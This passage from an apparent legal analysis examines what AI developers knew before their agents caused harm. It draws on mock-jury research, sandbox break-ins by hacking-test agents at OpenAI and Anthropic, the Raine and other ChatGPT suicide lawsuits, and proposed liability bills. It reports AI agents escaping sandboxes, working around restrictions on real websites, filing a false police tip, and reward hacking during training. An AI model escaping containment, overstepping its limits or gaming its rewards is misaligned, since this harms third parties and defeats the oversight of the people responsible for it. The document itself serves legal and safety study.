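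This rule is awkward because a company that rarely looks at its records will receive few warnings. Before the summer, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of those 141,006 runs would have missed all six break-ins about 96 percent of the time, and a sample of 10,000 would have missed them about 64 percent of the time. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, and a company with Anthropic's expertise could have worked that out. Failing to do so is negligent. It would be wilful blindness only if someone had strongly suspected a break-in and kept the sample small to avoid finding it.

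OpenAI's warnings carry more weight because they came one after another and the company made a decision after each. Each warning also changed what it could later say in its defense. On July 7, its staff could still believe that blocking the known routes would be enough. By July 20, they knew that agents had found another route almost at once. If OpenAI had restarted the same tests in September with only the latest flaw repaired, it would have been trusting a kind of fix that had just failed, and its case would be much closer to that of the leather-spray directors.

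A rival's accident is a weaker warning to a company than one of its own, but a stronger one than a laboratory experiment, because it shows that the harm can happen to a real victim in ordinary testing. Companies can fairly answer that their systems are different from the rival's, but that is a bad excuse for not checking them. Anthropic itself pointed out such a difference, noting that OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw while its own had used an open connection. It found that connection only because it looked for any way that a model could have reached the internet, and it would have missed it if it had searched only for OpenAI's flaw.

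After July 21, a developer that ran hacking tests without checking whether its agents could get out was at least careless. If it had read OpenAI's report, found that its own agents shared a server, and still left them unmonitored, it would have trouble naming any fact its trust was based on. Whether it had accepted the harm would still depend on what its managers thought about those facts.

The warning also covered only some kinds of misbehavior. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. An executive who knew only about the break-ins had reason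 to expect more attacks on computers, but could have accepted that risk without having thought of false police reports, which are a different kind of event.

### Pauses before and after the public found out

Courts ask what people thought when they made a decision, so what they did later is only indirect evidence. OpenAI's response after July 20 was expensive. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company paused some training for that long. OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But by then the break-in was public, and state attorneys general were asking OpenAI to preserve its documents. A company that had been indifferent to the danger in early July would have had the same reasons to pause in August, so the response is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had been indifferent.

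Steps that a company takes before outsiders know of a problem are more revealing. The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favor is that it took the server down on July 5, when nobody outside the company was complaining. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of trouble and a week before it told the public. In February, it had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair. These steps count against indifference, but they also prove that Anthropic knew about the danger, just as the robbers' choice of a sandbag proved that they knew the strap could kill.

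Another sign is how much of its past a company lets outsiders examine. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and lets employees share confidential information, so there is a real risk that METR will find a warning somebody ignored. OpenAI deserves credit for quickly handing over many transcripts, but it excluded the weeks with the most important warnings from the inquiry.

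OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the June 27 test continue, whereas at the time they needed a reason to stop it. The rule matters mainly for future accidents. An employee who lets a test continue after a similar alert, without showing that the alert is false, will be departing from a written standard that OpenAI adopted because of the Hugging Face incident. If a manager approved the departure, it will be much harder to describe as an oversight.

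Anthropic has gone further on one point. In August, it described a new monitor for its own tests that blocks an agent's action and ends the run if the agent unexpectedly gets online. In October, it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. If some of the website incidents happened after the monitor was in place, the suspension would be a good example of a company choosing a stronger remedy after the first fell short. The Philadelphia tip isn't evidence of this, because it came in July, before Anthropic described the monitor. Anthropic will probably want to restore access, since some abilities are hard to test without it. Whoever approves that will know what happened last time and will need to explain what has changed.

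## How jurors judge companies that studied the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about what their staff knew and when. If someone injured by a model sues in the United States, a jury may have to decide what those records prove. Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, unlike the German and Italian judges who ruled on leather sprays and steelworks, so researchers have studied jurors by asking members of the public to judge invented cases. The results suggest how jurors would interpret evidence of what a developer knew. None of the experiments described here involved an AI developer, so applying them to one takes some guesswork.

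### The chairman who did not care

*Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) reports an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a company chairman who hears that a new program will raise profits but harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read the "harm" version, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 23 percent of those who read the "help" version said he helped it intentionally.

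Knobe found the same pattern when he told 42 other people about a lieutenant who orders soldiers up a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 percent called that intentional, compared with 30 percent when it took them out of danger. Across both experiments, people assigned a lot of blame for bad side effects (4.8 out of 6) but little praise for good ones (1.4), and Knobe thought this might explain the difference. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that retested 28 published findings with participants in more than 30 countries, reproduced the chairman result.

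A German lawyer would agree with the majority about the harmful program, because the chairman was certain that it would do damage. He also said that he didn't care, which executives rarely do. Knobe did not ask about a chairman who hears that a program *might* do harm and trusts that it won't, so his experiment doesn't show where people draw the line between accepting a harm and carelessly trusting that it won't happen. It does suggest that jurors who are appalled by a harm will be quicker to call it intentional. A judge's instructions may not correct this. Malle and Nelson (2003) argue that people's everyday concept of intention interferes when they have to learn a legal definition that differs slightly from it.

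*When Does Knowledge Become Intent?* (Mueller, Solan and Darley, 2012) came closer to a developer's situation. It described a worker electrocuted during an emergency repair and varied how likely the employer had thought this was. According to the summary in *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014), 35 percent of people said a reckless employer had acted intentionally even when he had put the chance at only 3 percent. Whether he knew which worker would be hurt made no difference, at least within a limited group, but it was essential that he knew how the harm would happen. This matches what the courts required in the Berlin racing and ThyssenKrupp cases.

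The 35 percent figure should worry developers that publish test rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 broke out of its weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, and a juror could easily mistake that rate for a 3 percent chance that someone would get hurt.

### Knowing and reckless look alike

In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can tell the *Model Penal Code*'s mental states apart. They wrote 30 short stories in which a man called John causes harm. In one story, he leaves planks on a trail and cyclists crash into them. Each story had five versions, which differed only in John's state of mind. In three of the versions, he is practically certain that cyclists will crash, is aware of a substantial risk, or doesn't notice the danger. The experiments had 1,326 participants in total.

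In one experiment, 196 people read the stories without any legal definitions and rated how much punishment John deserved. They punished purposeful harm most and blameless harm least, as the Code's drafters would have expected. But their ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 stories, and in one of those they punished the reckless John more harshly.

Another 201 people matched each story to a mental state with the definitions in front of them. They recognized recklessness only 40 percent of the time and mistook it for knowledge 42 percent of the time. Guessing would have been correct about 20 percent of the time. Nine criminal law professors classified 84 percent of the stories correctly, so the stories were reasonably clear.

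Ginther and colleagues then tried to make the task easier in new experiments with 1,613 people. They removed the phrase "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness, because a person who knows that harm is coming also disregards the risk. They also simplified the other definitions.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers in 2011 | Correct answers with the new definitions | Average punishment with the new definitions (0 to 9) |
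|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowing | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Reckless | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligent | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

Changing the stories helped more. When John "realizes it is very likely" that the harm will occur but acts anyway, 42 percent of people recognized recklessness. When he "realizes there is some risk", 70 percent did. Accuracy averaged 59 percent across all the new phrases. But people punished knowing and reckless harm about equally. Many apparently saw the difference but didn't think it made John much less blameworthy.

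This matters less in a claim for punitive damages than in a murder trial, because California's test of conscious disregard doesn't require certainty. The more important distinction for a developer is between noticing a risk and missing it. People were more lenient toward the negligent John, who missed the risk (3.4), than toward the reckless John, who noticed it (4.8). A developer's lawyers can therefore expect more sympathy if they say that nobody saw the danger than if they say that managers saw it and thought it was small.

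None of the stories tested careless trust, where someone sees the danger but honestly believes that all will be well. The negligent John overlooks the danger, while the reckless John sees it and, in some of the original versions, "decides to risk it" or "simply doesn't care". People's punishments were not significantly harsher for the John who doesn't care than for the one who decides to risk it. That might mean that indifference adds little in their eyes, but it might also be because the John who decides to risk it doesn't sound very concerned either.

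Later experiments had people judge someone's state of mind about an existing fact, such as whether a man knows that his briefcase contains drugs, rather than about a result. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, found that people could apply the Code's categories largely as its drafters had assumed. But participants tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. A case against Northmoor, the fictional seller of a coding agent, would involve both facts and results. Jurors might judge fairly well whether its executives knew that the agent used stray passwords, but much less well whether they knew that a customer would be hurt.

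Real jurors also have to infer the defendant's state of mind from conflicting evidence, whereas the researchers told these participants what John was thinking. Jurors discuss the case with one another before deciding, which might correct some mistakes or spread them.

### Punishing the company that did the sums

Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, argued in 2000 that liability should depend on how safe a product a company chose to make, and that analyzing the risk first should not count against it. He had asked 489 people eligible for jury service about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A better design would have cost $400 per car, or $40 million altogether, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company left the design alone and people died. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages and said whether they would award any, and how much. A sequel with 206 people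 tested other versions. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reports these results:

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued a life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
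| An engineer's analysis that the company never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |

By the regulator's standard, the company was right to keep the design, because ten lives at $3 million each come to $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of changing it. The company wasn't negligent under Learned Hand's formula either, yet it faced the largest award. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor, a number jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. Even when the company had ignored its analysis, the median award was three times as high as with no analysis, which fits this explanation.

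The analysis raised the amount of the award but barely changed how many participants wanted to punish the company. The company that did no analysis had thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it was significant, which is close to careless trust. Even so, 85 percent of participants favored punitive damages against it. This result deserves more attention than the size of the awards, since it suggests that jurors may not give a company much credit for hoping that no harm will occur.

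In every version of the experiment, the company left the danger in place until after the accident. Nobody judged a company that studied the risk and then fixed most of it, which is what a careful AI developer would say it had done. The experiment therefore does not show that jurors punish companies for looking for danger.

The real verdicts Viscusi discusses have the same limitation. In a Georgia case about fuel tanks on General Motors trucks, jurors had heard about a 1973 memorandum by an engineer, Edward Ivey, which valued preventing fuel-fed fires at $2.20 per new car. They awarded $101 million in punitive damages, and in interviews they repeatedly said of General Motors that "they knew". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had heard about the same memorandum awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. According to the plaintiffs, moving the tank would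 have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculates that with a proper value for human life, the benefit would have been about $77 per car. So General Motors had both made a bad decision and written it down, and we can't tell from the verdict which angered the jury more.

Judges also reduce or overturn some awards. The trial judge cut the Malibu award to about $1.1 billion. A South Carolina jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle to improve, but a federal appeals court threw them out in 2001. A company deciding whether to study a danger still has to consider what a jury might award, because that affects the settlement.

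MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought Viscusi's results were predictable after the controversy over Ford's calculations for the Pinto. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticized related work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie that blamed jurors' poor judgments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it had been likely all along. Two other findings from Viscusi's research are relevant to AI. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he reports that jurors made particularly large errors about improbable accidents that would cause severe losses, and that state judges did better. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions written to help them set sensible amounts.

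### The candor problem

If test results and warnings prove that a developer knew of a risk, the developer that tests most carefully and writes most frankly creates the most evidence against itself. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect AI companies' lawyers to push for less candor, which they call the "rational legal move".

Viscusi thinks something similar happened at General Motors. In 2014 the company recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, a problem it had classed for years as a matter of "convenience". It had told its staff to avoid the word "defect". People there spoke of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it. Viscusi suggests that the company had learned from earlier verdicts not to study safety openly, although he admits that nobody has established the link.

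General Motors fared badly by staying silent about its defective switches. It paid a $35 million fine, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. The recall would have cost about $100 million, while preventing just the 13 deaths the company first acknowledged was worth $118 million by the government's figures. A proper analysis could therefore have shown that the switches were worth replacing.

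The candor problem also involves telling careful companies from indifferent ones. Suppose 100 developers have each released an agent that hurt someone. Fifty had tried hard to avoid harm and fifty were indifferent to it. Before release, 45 of the careful developers and 15 of the indifferent ones measured the danger. A jury that punished every developer with a bad test result on file would punish 60 developers, three-quarters of them careful, and would spare 35 indifferent ones that never measured the danger.

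Now suppose that 40 of the 45 careful developers added a serious safeguard after seeing the result, but only 3 of the 15 indifferent ones did. If the jury punished only companies that had measured the danger and added no serious safeguard, it would punish 17, of which 12 were indifferent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a jury should ask what the company did with its report. The jury would still miss the 35 indifferent companies that never tested.

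### Why refusing to test is a poor defense

A developer that skips its tests gains very little in a claim for ordinary compensation. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have discovered, so failing to test can itself be negligent. Honest warnings also hurt a developer less in such a claim than VandeHei and Allen suggest, because a plaintiff can usually show from published research or a competitor's accident that the danger was foreseeable, without the defendant's files.

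Ignorance protects a company more against punitive damages, because California requires that the company was aware of the probable dangerous consequences. The wilful blindness doctrine removes part of this protection, but it doesn't cover a manager who never suspected a problem. California courts have also let jurors draw conclusions from poor testing. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), an appeals court upheld punitive damages against a tampon maker that had tested its product inadequately despite customer complaints. So a developer may escape punitive damages if it stays ignorant before anybody complains, but it risks them if it receives complaints and still doesn't test.

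Documented precautions are the best defense against a claim for punitive damages, because it is hard to argue that managers consciously disregarded a danger when they measured it, paid for a safeguard and checked whether it worked. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to defend themselves this way. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, says companies that use autonomous systems should document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behavior as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is a consultant's opinion rather than an experimental result, but it fits how people in the experiments reacted to known risks.

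In a negligence claim, precautions help a company only if they were good enough. A jury can find that Northmoor's executives sincerely tried to stop the agent from using stray passwords and still make the company pay, because a reasonable developer would have done more. Northmoor's records can also hurt its case if they describe a safeguard it never installed, because the plaintiff can use them as proof that the company knew what to do.

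### Repairs and protected reports

Companies sometimes worry that fixing a product will be taken as an admission of fault. Rule 407, the federal rule against using later repairs to prove fault, covers "culpable conduct" as well as negligence, so the protection extends to claims for punitive damages. But if a developer claims that no safeguard was possible, the plaintiff can point to the one it later installed. California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply when a plaintiff sues over a defective product without having to prove fault.

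Rule 407 does little to encourage candor, because courts have generally applied it to the repair and not to the investigation that led to it. A plaintiff might therefore use a company's incident report even if the judge excludes evidence of the fix. The rule also doesn't cover records of tests done before the injury, which best prove what a developer knew at release. Viscusi told all his participants that the company had changed its design after the accident. Real jurors often wouldn't hear this, but it can't explain why the awards differed, since every participant was told.

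Legislatures can make candor less of a disadvantage by requiring everyone to disclose. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that must report an incident can't gain an advantage over its rivals by keeping quiet. But a duty to disclose doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the disclosures to prove negligence or seek punitive damages, and a company that breaks the duty gives the plaintiff another argument.

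Protecting the analysis itself would go further, and Viscusi wants companies to have some protection of this kind. Congress already protects analyses of dangerous roads. States identify hazardous places to get federal money for repairs, and federal law keeps the data they compile for this purpose out of damages suits. Without that protection, a state that surveyed its roads thoroughly would be giving plaintiffs a list of the dangers it knew about. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), but held that it does not protect records that agencies collected for other purposes.

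A similar law for AI would protect Northmoor's test report in both kinds of claim, but it would hurt the people harmed by its agent much more when they sought punitive damages. They could still prove negligence by asking an expert what a competent developer would have found. To win punitive damages, they have to prove what Northmoor's executives actually knew, and the report may be the only good evidence of that. A blanket privilege would therefore help indifferent developers most. It would be better to protect a report only if the company acted on it within a reasonable time, which would let developers record bad results safely without protecting those who ignored them.

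## Lawsuits and bills that turn on what developers knew

Plaintiffs in dozens of American lawsuits now claim that an AI developer knew its product was dangerous. None of the cases described here has yet produced a finding on that point. A complaint gives one side's account, and lawyers can plead parts of it "on information and belief", meaning they expect to find the proof later. A judge who lets a claim go ahead has only assumed the allegations are true. In one family's suit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, a judge let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

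### The Raine family's amended complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They amended their complaint in October, a change that the news alert *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) described as a move "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Ostrovsky (2025) attributed that description to the family's lawyers and noted that the new theory could raise the damages.

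The legal claims are more modest than the announcement. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers sue for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. To seek punitive damages, they allege "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors, which doesn't require an intent to injure under California law. They come closest to alleging intent when they cite a state law against deliberately encouraging a suicide, but they support that claim with what ChatGPT wrote, not what any person at OpenAI wanted. The conduct they call intentional is the removal of safeguards. ThyssenKrupp's executives also left out a safeguard on purpose, but the Italian courts found that none of them had accepted the deaths.

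The family's lawyers rely heavily on two decisions by OpenAI. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with rules that required the model to give distressed users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead asked the model to take extra care with them. The family alleges that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged.

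The wording of these rules does not establish that motive. They also told the model to suggest outside help, offer crisis resources and not encourage or enable self-harm. Someone at OpenAI may have believed, with some basis, that a flat refusal is a bad response to a person in despair. The case for conscious disregard would be much stronger if the people who changed the rules were discussing how to keep users in the app.

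Another allegation concerns a senior person, as California's rule on punitive damages against companies requires. According to Edelson PC, Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by a day, cut months of safety testing to a week and overruled staff who wanted more time. If that is true, he knew the testing was incomplete, but not necessarily that the missing tests would have revealed a danger to suicidal teenagers.

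OpenAI later published results that suggest what longer tests would have found. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 percent when they continued the conversation. The lower score appeared in August 2025, four months after Adam died. That same month, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI either discovered this before the launch and released the model anyway, or learned it in the months that followed. In the second case, a court would need to know whether OpenAI learned it in time to protect Adam.

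The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have intervened, but weaker evidence of what any manager knew, because the flags may have gone unread. A jury would learn more from knowing who decided that even a high-confidence flag should not stop a conversation, and what that person expected to happen.

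According to Wikipedia's article *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI replies that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, sought advice elsewhere, got around the safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character, and received more than a hundred suggestions to contact crisis resources. Most of this concerns whether ChatGPT caused his death. The suggestions also bear on whether OpenAI accepted the risk of harm, since a working precaution is evidence that it didn't. But if anyone was monitoring the conversations, the repeated suggestions were also signs that the precaution wasn't enough for Adam.

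The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among the ChatGPT cases that lawyers asked the court to coordinate. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. By December, 33 suits had been coordinated, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

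Any of these plaintiffs who were hurt after the Raines' first complaint reached OpenAI in August 2025 may find it easier than the others to prove what the company knew. They can point to the complaint as a warning, which the Raines cannot do because Adam died before it was filed. OpenAI could dispute the complaint's allegations, but it could no longer say that nobody had told it of such a danger.

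### "Some users" and one user

Jacob Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities after ChatGPT, his lawyers allege, encouraged his belief that he had a theory of faster-than-light travel. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT "knowing the product would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis". American courts would probably not treat this statistical knowledge as intent, even if it were proved, because the victims could be anyone. It could still support punitive damages if OpenAI knew of a cheap way to protect most of the victims and declined to use it.

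Large numbers can also look like admissions when they are not. The Raines' lawyers quote an interview from September 2025 in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and "still died". He got there by taking roughly 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assuming that a tenth of the world's people used ChatGPT:

15,000 × 10% = 1,500

The answer would be the same whether ChatGPT had saved lives, caused deaths or made no difference. It shows that Altman knew many suicidal people were using the product, which is a good reason to test it carefully. It doesn't show that he thought the product was killing them.

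Paul Hebert's suit, filed in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer. If employees read and understood those messages, they knew that a particular person was in danger, and the leniency courts show toward risks to unidentified people would no longer apply. If nobody read the messages, OpenAI was at most careless, unless managers had arranged things so that nobody would have to read them.

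### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. In the complaint, Attorney General James Uthmeier calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for suicides and for playing a part in mass shootings. He also wants to hold Altman personally liable, as Stan reports. The suit followed an investigation that had grown to include possible criminal charges, according to News Service of Florida's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). In September, Uthmeier asked the court to halt OpenAI's development work.

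A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction halting development would look mainly at future danger, so the past attitude of OpenAI's managers would matter less. A homicide conviction over a shooting would require far more proof. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by culpable negligence, which its courts describe as reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would have to prove such disregard beyond reasonable doubt and explain why the gunman's own decision to kill did not break the causal link between ChatGPT and the deaths.

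On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI too. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The complaints therefore don't show that eight independent investigations reached the same conclusion.

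State consumer-protection laws, the usual basis for claims like these, can also give words about intention unexpected meanings. Arizona's law allows civil penalties for "wilful" violations, and it counts a violation as wilful if the business knew *or should have known* that its conduct was of the prohibited kind. If Arizona won such a penalty against OpenAI, journalists could truthfully call the company's conduct wilful even if the state had proved only negligence.

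The states' inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says about 700 agents carried out, are at an earlier stage. Over the summer, attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. The request accuses nobody and doesn't commit the states to alleging any particular level of fault. It may still matter more than the complaints, because it covers messages and approvals from around July 7 that could show whether the people who restarted the test knew that agents had already been online.

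### What a prediction of catastrophe proves

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their models do not consistently act as intended and know of no reliable way to control them. Much of its evidence comes from the companies' leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic told investors in November that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

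The nonprofits want an injunction, not damages, and the law they are suing under does not require them to prove that the companies were careless or meant any harm. It does require private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which the companies will probably dispute.

In a suit over an actual injury, executives' warnings would mostly help to prove that the injury was foreseeable. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that when AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, they make it easier for a court to find that misuse foreseeable. An executive who has warned about dangerous AI for years also can't credibly testify that she never considered the danger.

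But a prediction about AI in general implies very little about one product. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes terribly, that her own company would be to blame in one such future in five, and that today's release would be the cause in one in a thousand of those. She then puts the chance that today's release causes a catastrophe at

0.25 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00005

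or 1 in 20,000. That may be far too great a risk to run, given what is at stake. It is no guide at all to whether the model will delete a customer's records or encourage a teenager's suicide, because neither is part of the prediction.

The nonprofits' lawyers could answer that going ahead despite such a belief is what acceptance means. The robbers in the leather-strap case also did not want anyone to die, but they wanted something else more. This is a serious argument about the harm the executives described, though a court would still have to consider the executives' usual reply that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. And if the executives' statements prove acceptance at all, they prove it only for a catastrophe that has not happened. As in the Berlin racing case, accepting one kind of harm does not mean accepting every other kind.

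The remark also dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed, so Altman can't have been describing the risks of a model that the company released nine years later.

Statements about a particular product are more useful, as long as lawyers read them in context. The Raines' lawyers quote Altman as saying that young people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". Altman said this in July 2025, after Adam's death, and he was talking about whether such conversations should be legally confidential. Out of context, the quote seems to describe the danger Adam faced. OpenAI's written warning that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra is much better evidence, because it concerned a specific model and came before the release.

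### What the bills would make prosecutors prove

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally get into a computer without authorization. When an AI agent breaks in, there may be no person who intended it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether the law reaches developers at all. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the law's use (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The gap would be narrower in Germany, where accepting a possible result can count as intending it. A manager there who accepted that an agent might alter a stranger's data could be guilty of an offense even if he would have preferred that it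 didn't.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had said beforehand that it would cover "reckless" design, but the bill seems to set a lower standard for developers. According to a Taiwanese news summary by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack. An operator would have to know that its agent would recklessly cause damage.

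If that summary is accurate, the developer's state of mind would hardly matter. Every leading company tests its models for hacking ability and publishes the results, so prosecutors could use those results to prove the developer's knowledge. The whole case would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence suit. A company that honestly misjudged its safeguards would be guilty of the same crime as one that didn't care whether they worked.

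Uthmeier's proposal for Florida may come closer to distinguishing between accepting a harm and hoping it won't happen. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that he wants criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes. Forkast, apparently describing the same legislation, reports that companies would be liable for failing to address *known* loopholes. A company that knows about a specific fault and leaves it open has made a decision. Much would depend on whether a company "knows" what only a junior engineer has noticed, and on whether a failed repair counts as addressing the problem.

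As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), a bill to protect children from chatbots, would create criminal penalties for companies that knew, or recklessly disregarded, that their chatbot encouraged suicide. That is a higher standard than "should have known", and it concerns the harmful behavior itself rather than a general ability.

| Rule | What the developer must have known or intended | What follows |
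|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act today | Someone must have intended the unauthorized access | Crime and civil claim |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | It knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Crime and civil claim |
| Florida proposal | It knew of a loophole and did not address it | Crime and civil claim |
| Children's chatbot bill, as introduced | It knew or recklessly disregarded that the chatbot encouraged suicide | Criminal fine |
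| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Compensation |

Other proposals concern only who can sue and for what. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help a company whose records Northmoor's agent deleted, since the company never had a contract with Northmoor. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If developers are liable for actions *because* nobody intended them, the victim should not have to prove that anyone accepted the harm.

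Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### Compensation without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, works largely this way and expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove what the developer knew. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once she has shown that it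 is likely.

One of the defenses does depend on knowledge. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defense. The test is what anyone in the world could have known, so a developer that had never heard of the reward-hacking experiments would be in the same position as the company that ran them.

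The directive would help a family like the Raines, because it covers death and medically recognized psychological harm. It would not help the company whose database Northmoor's agent damaged, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

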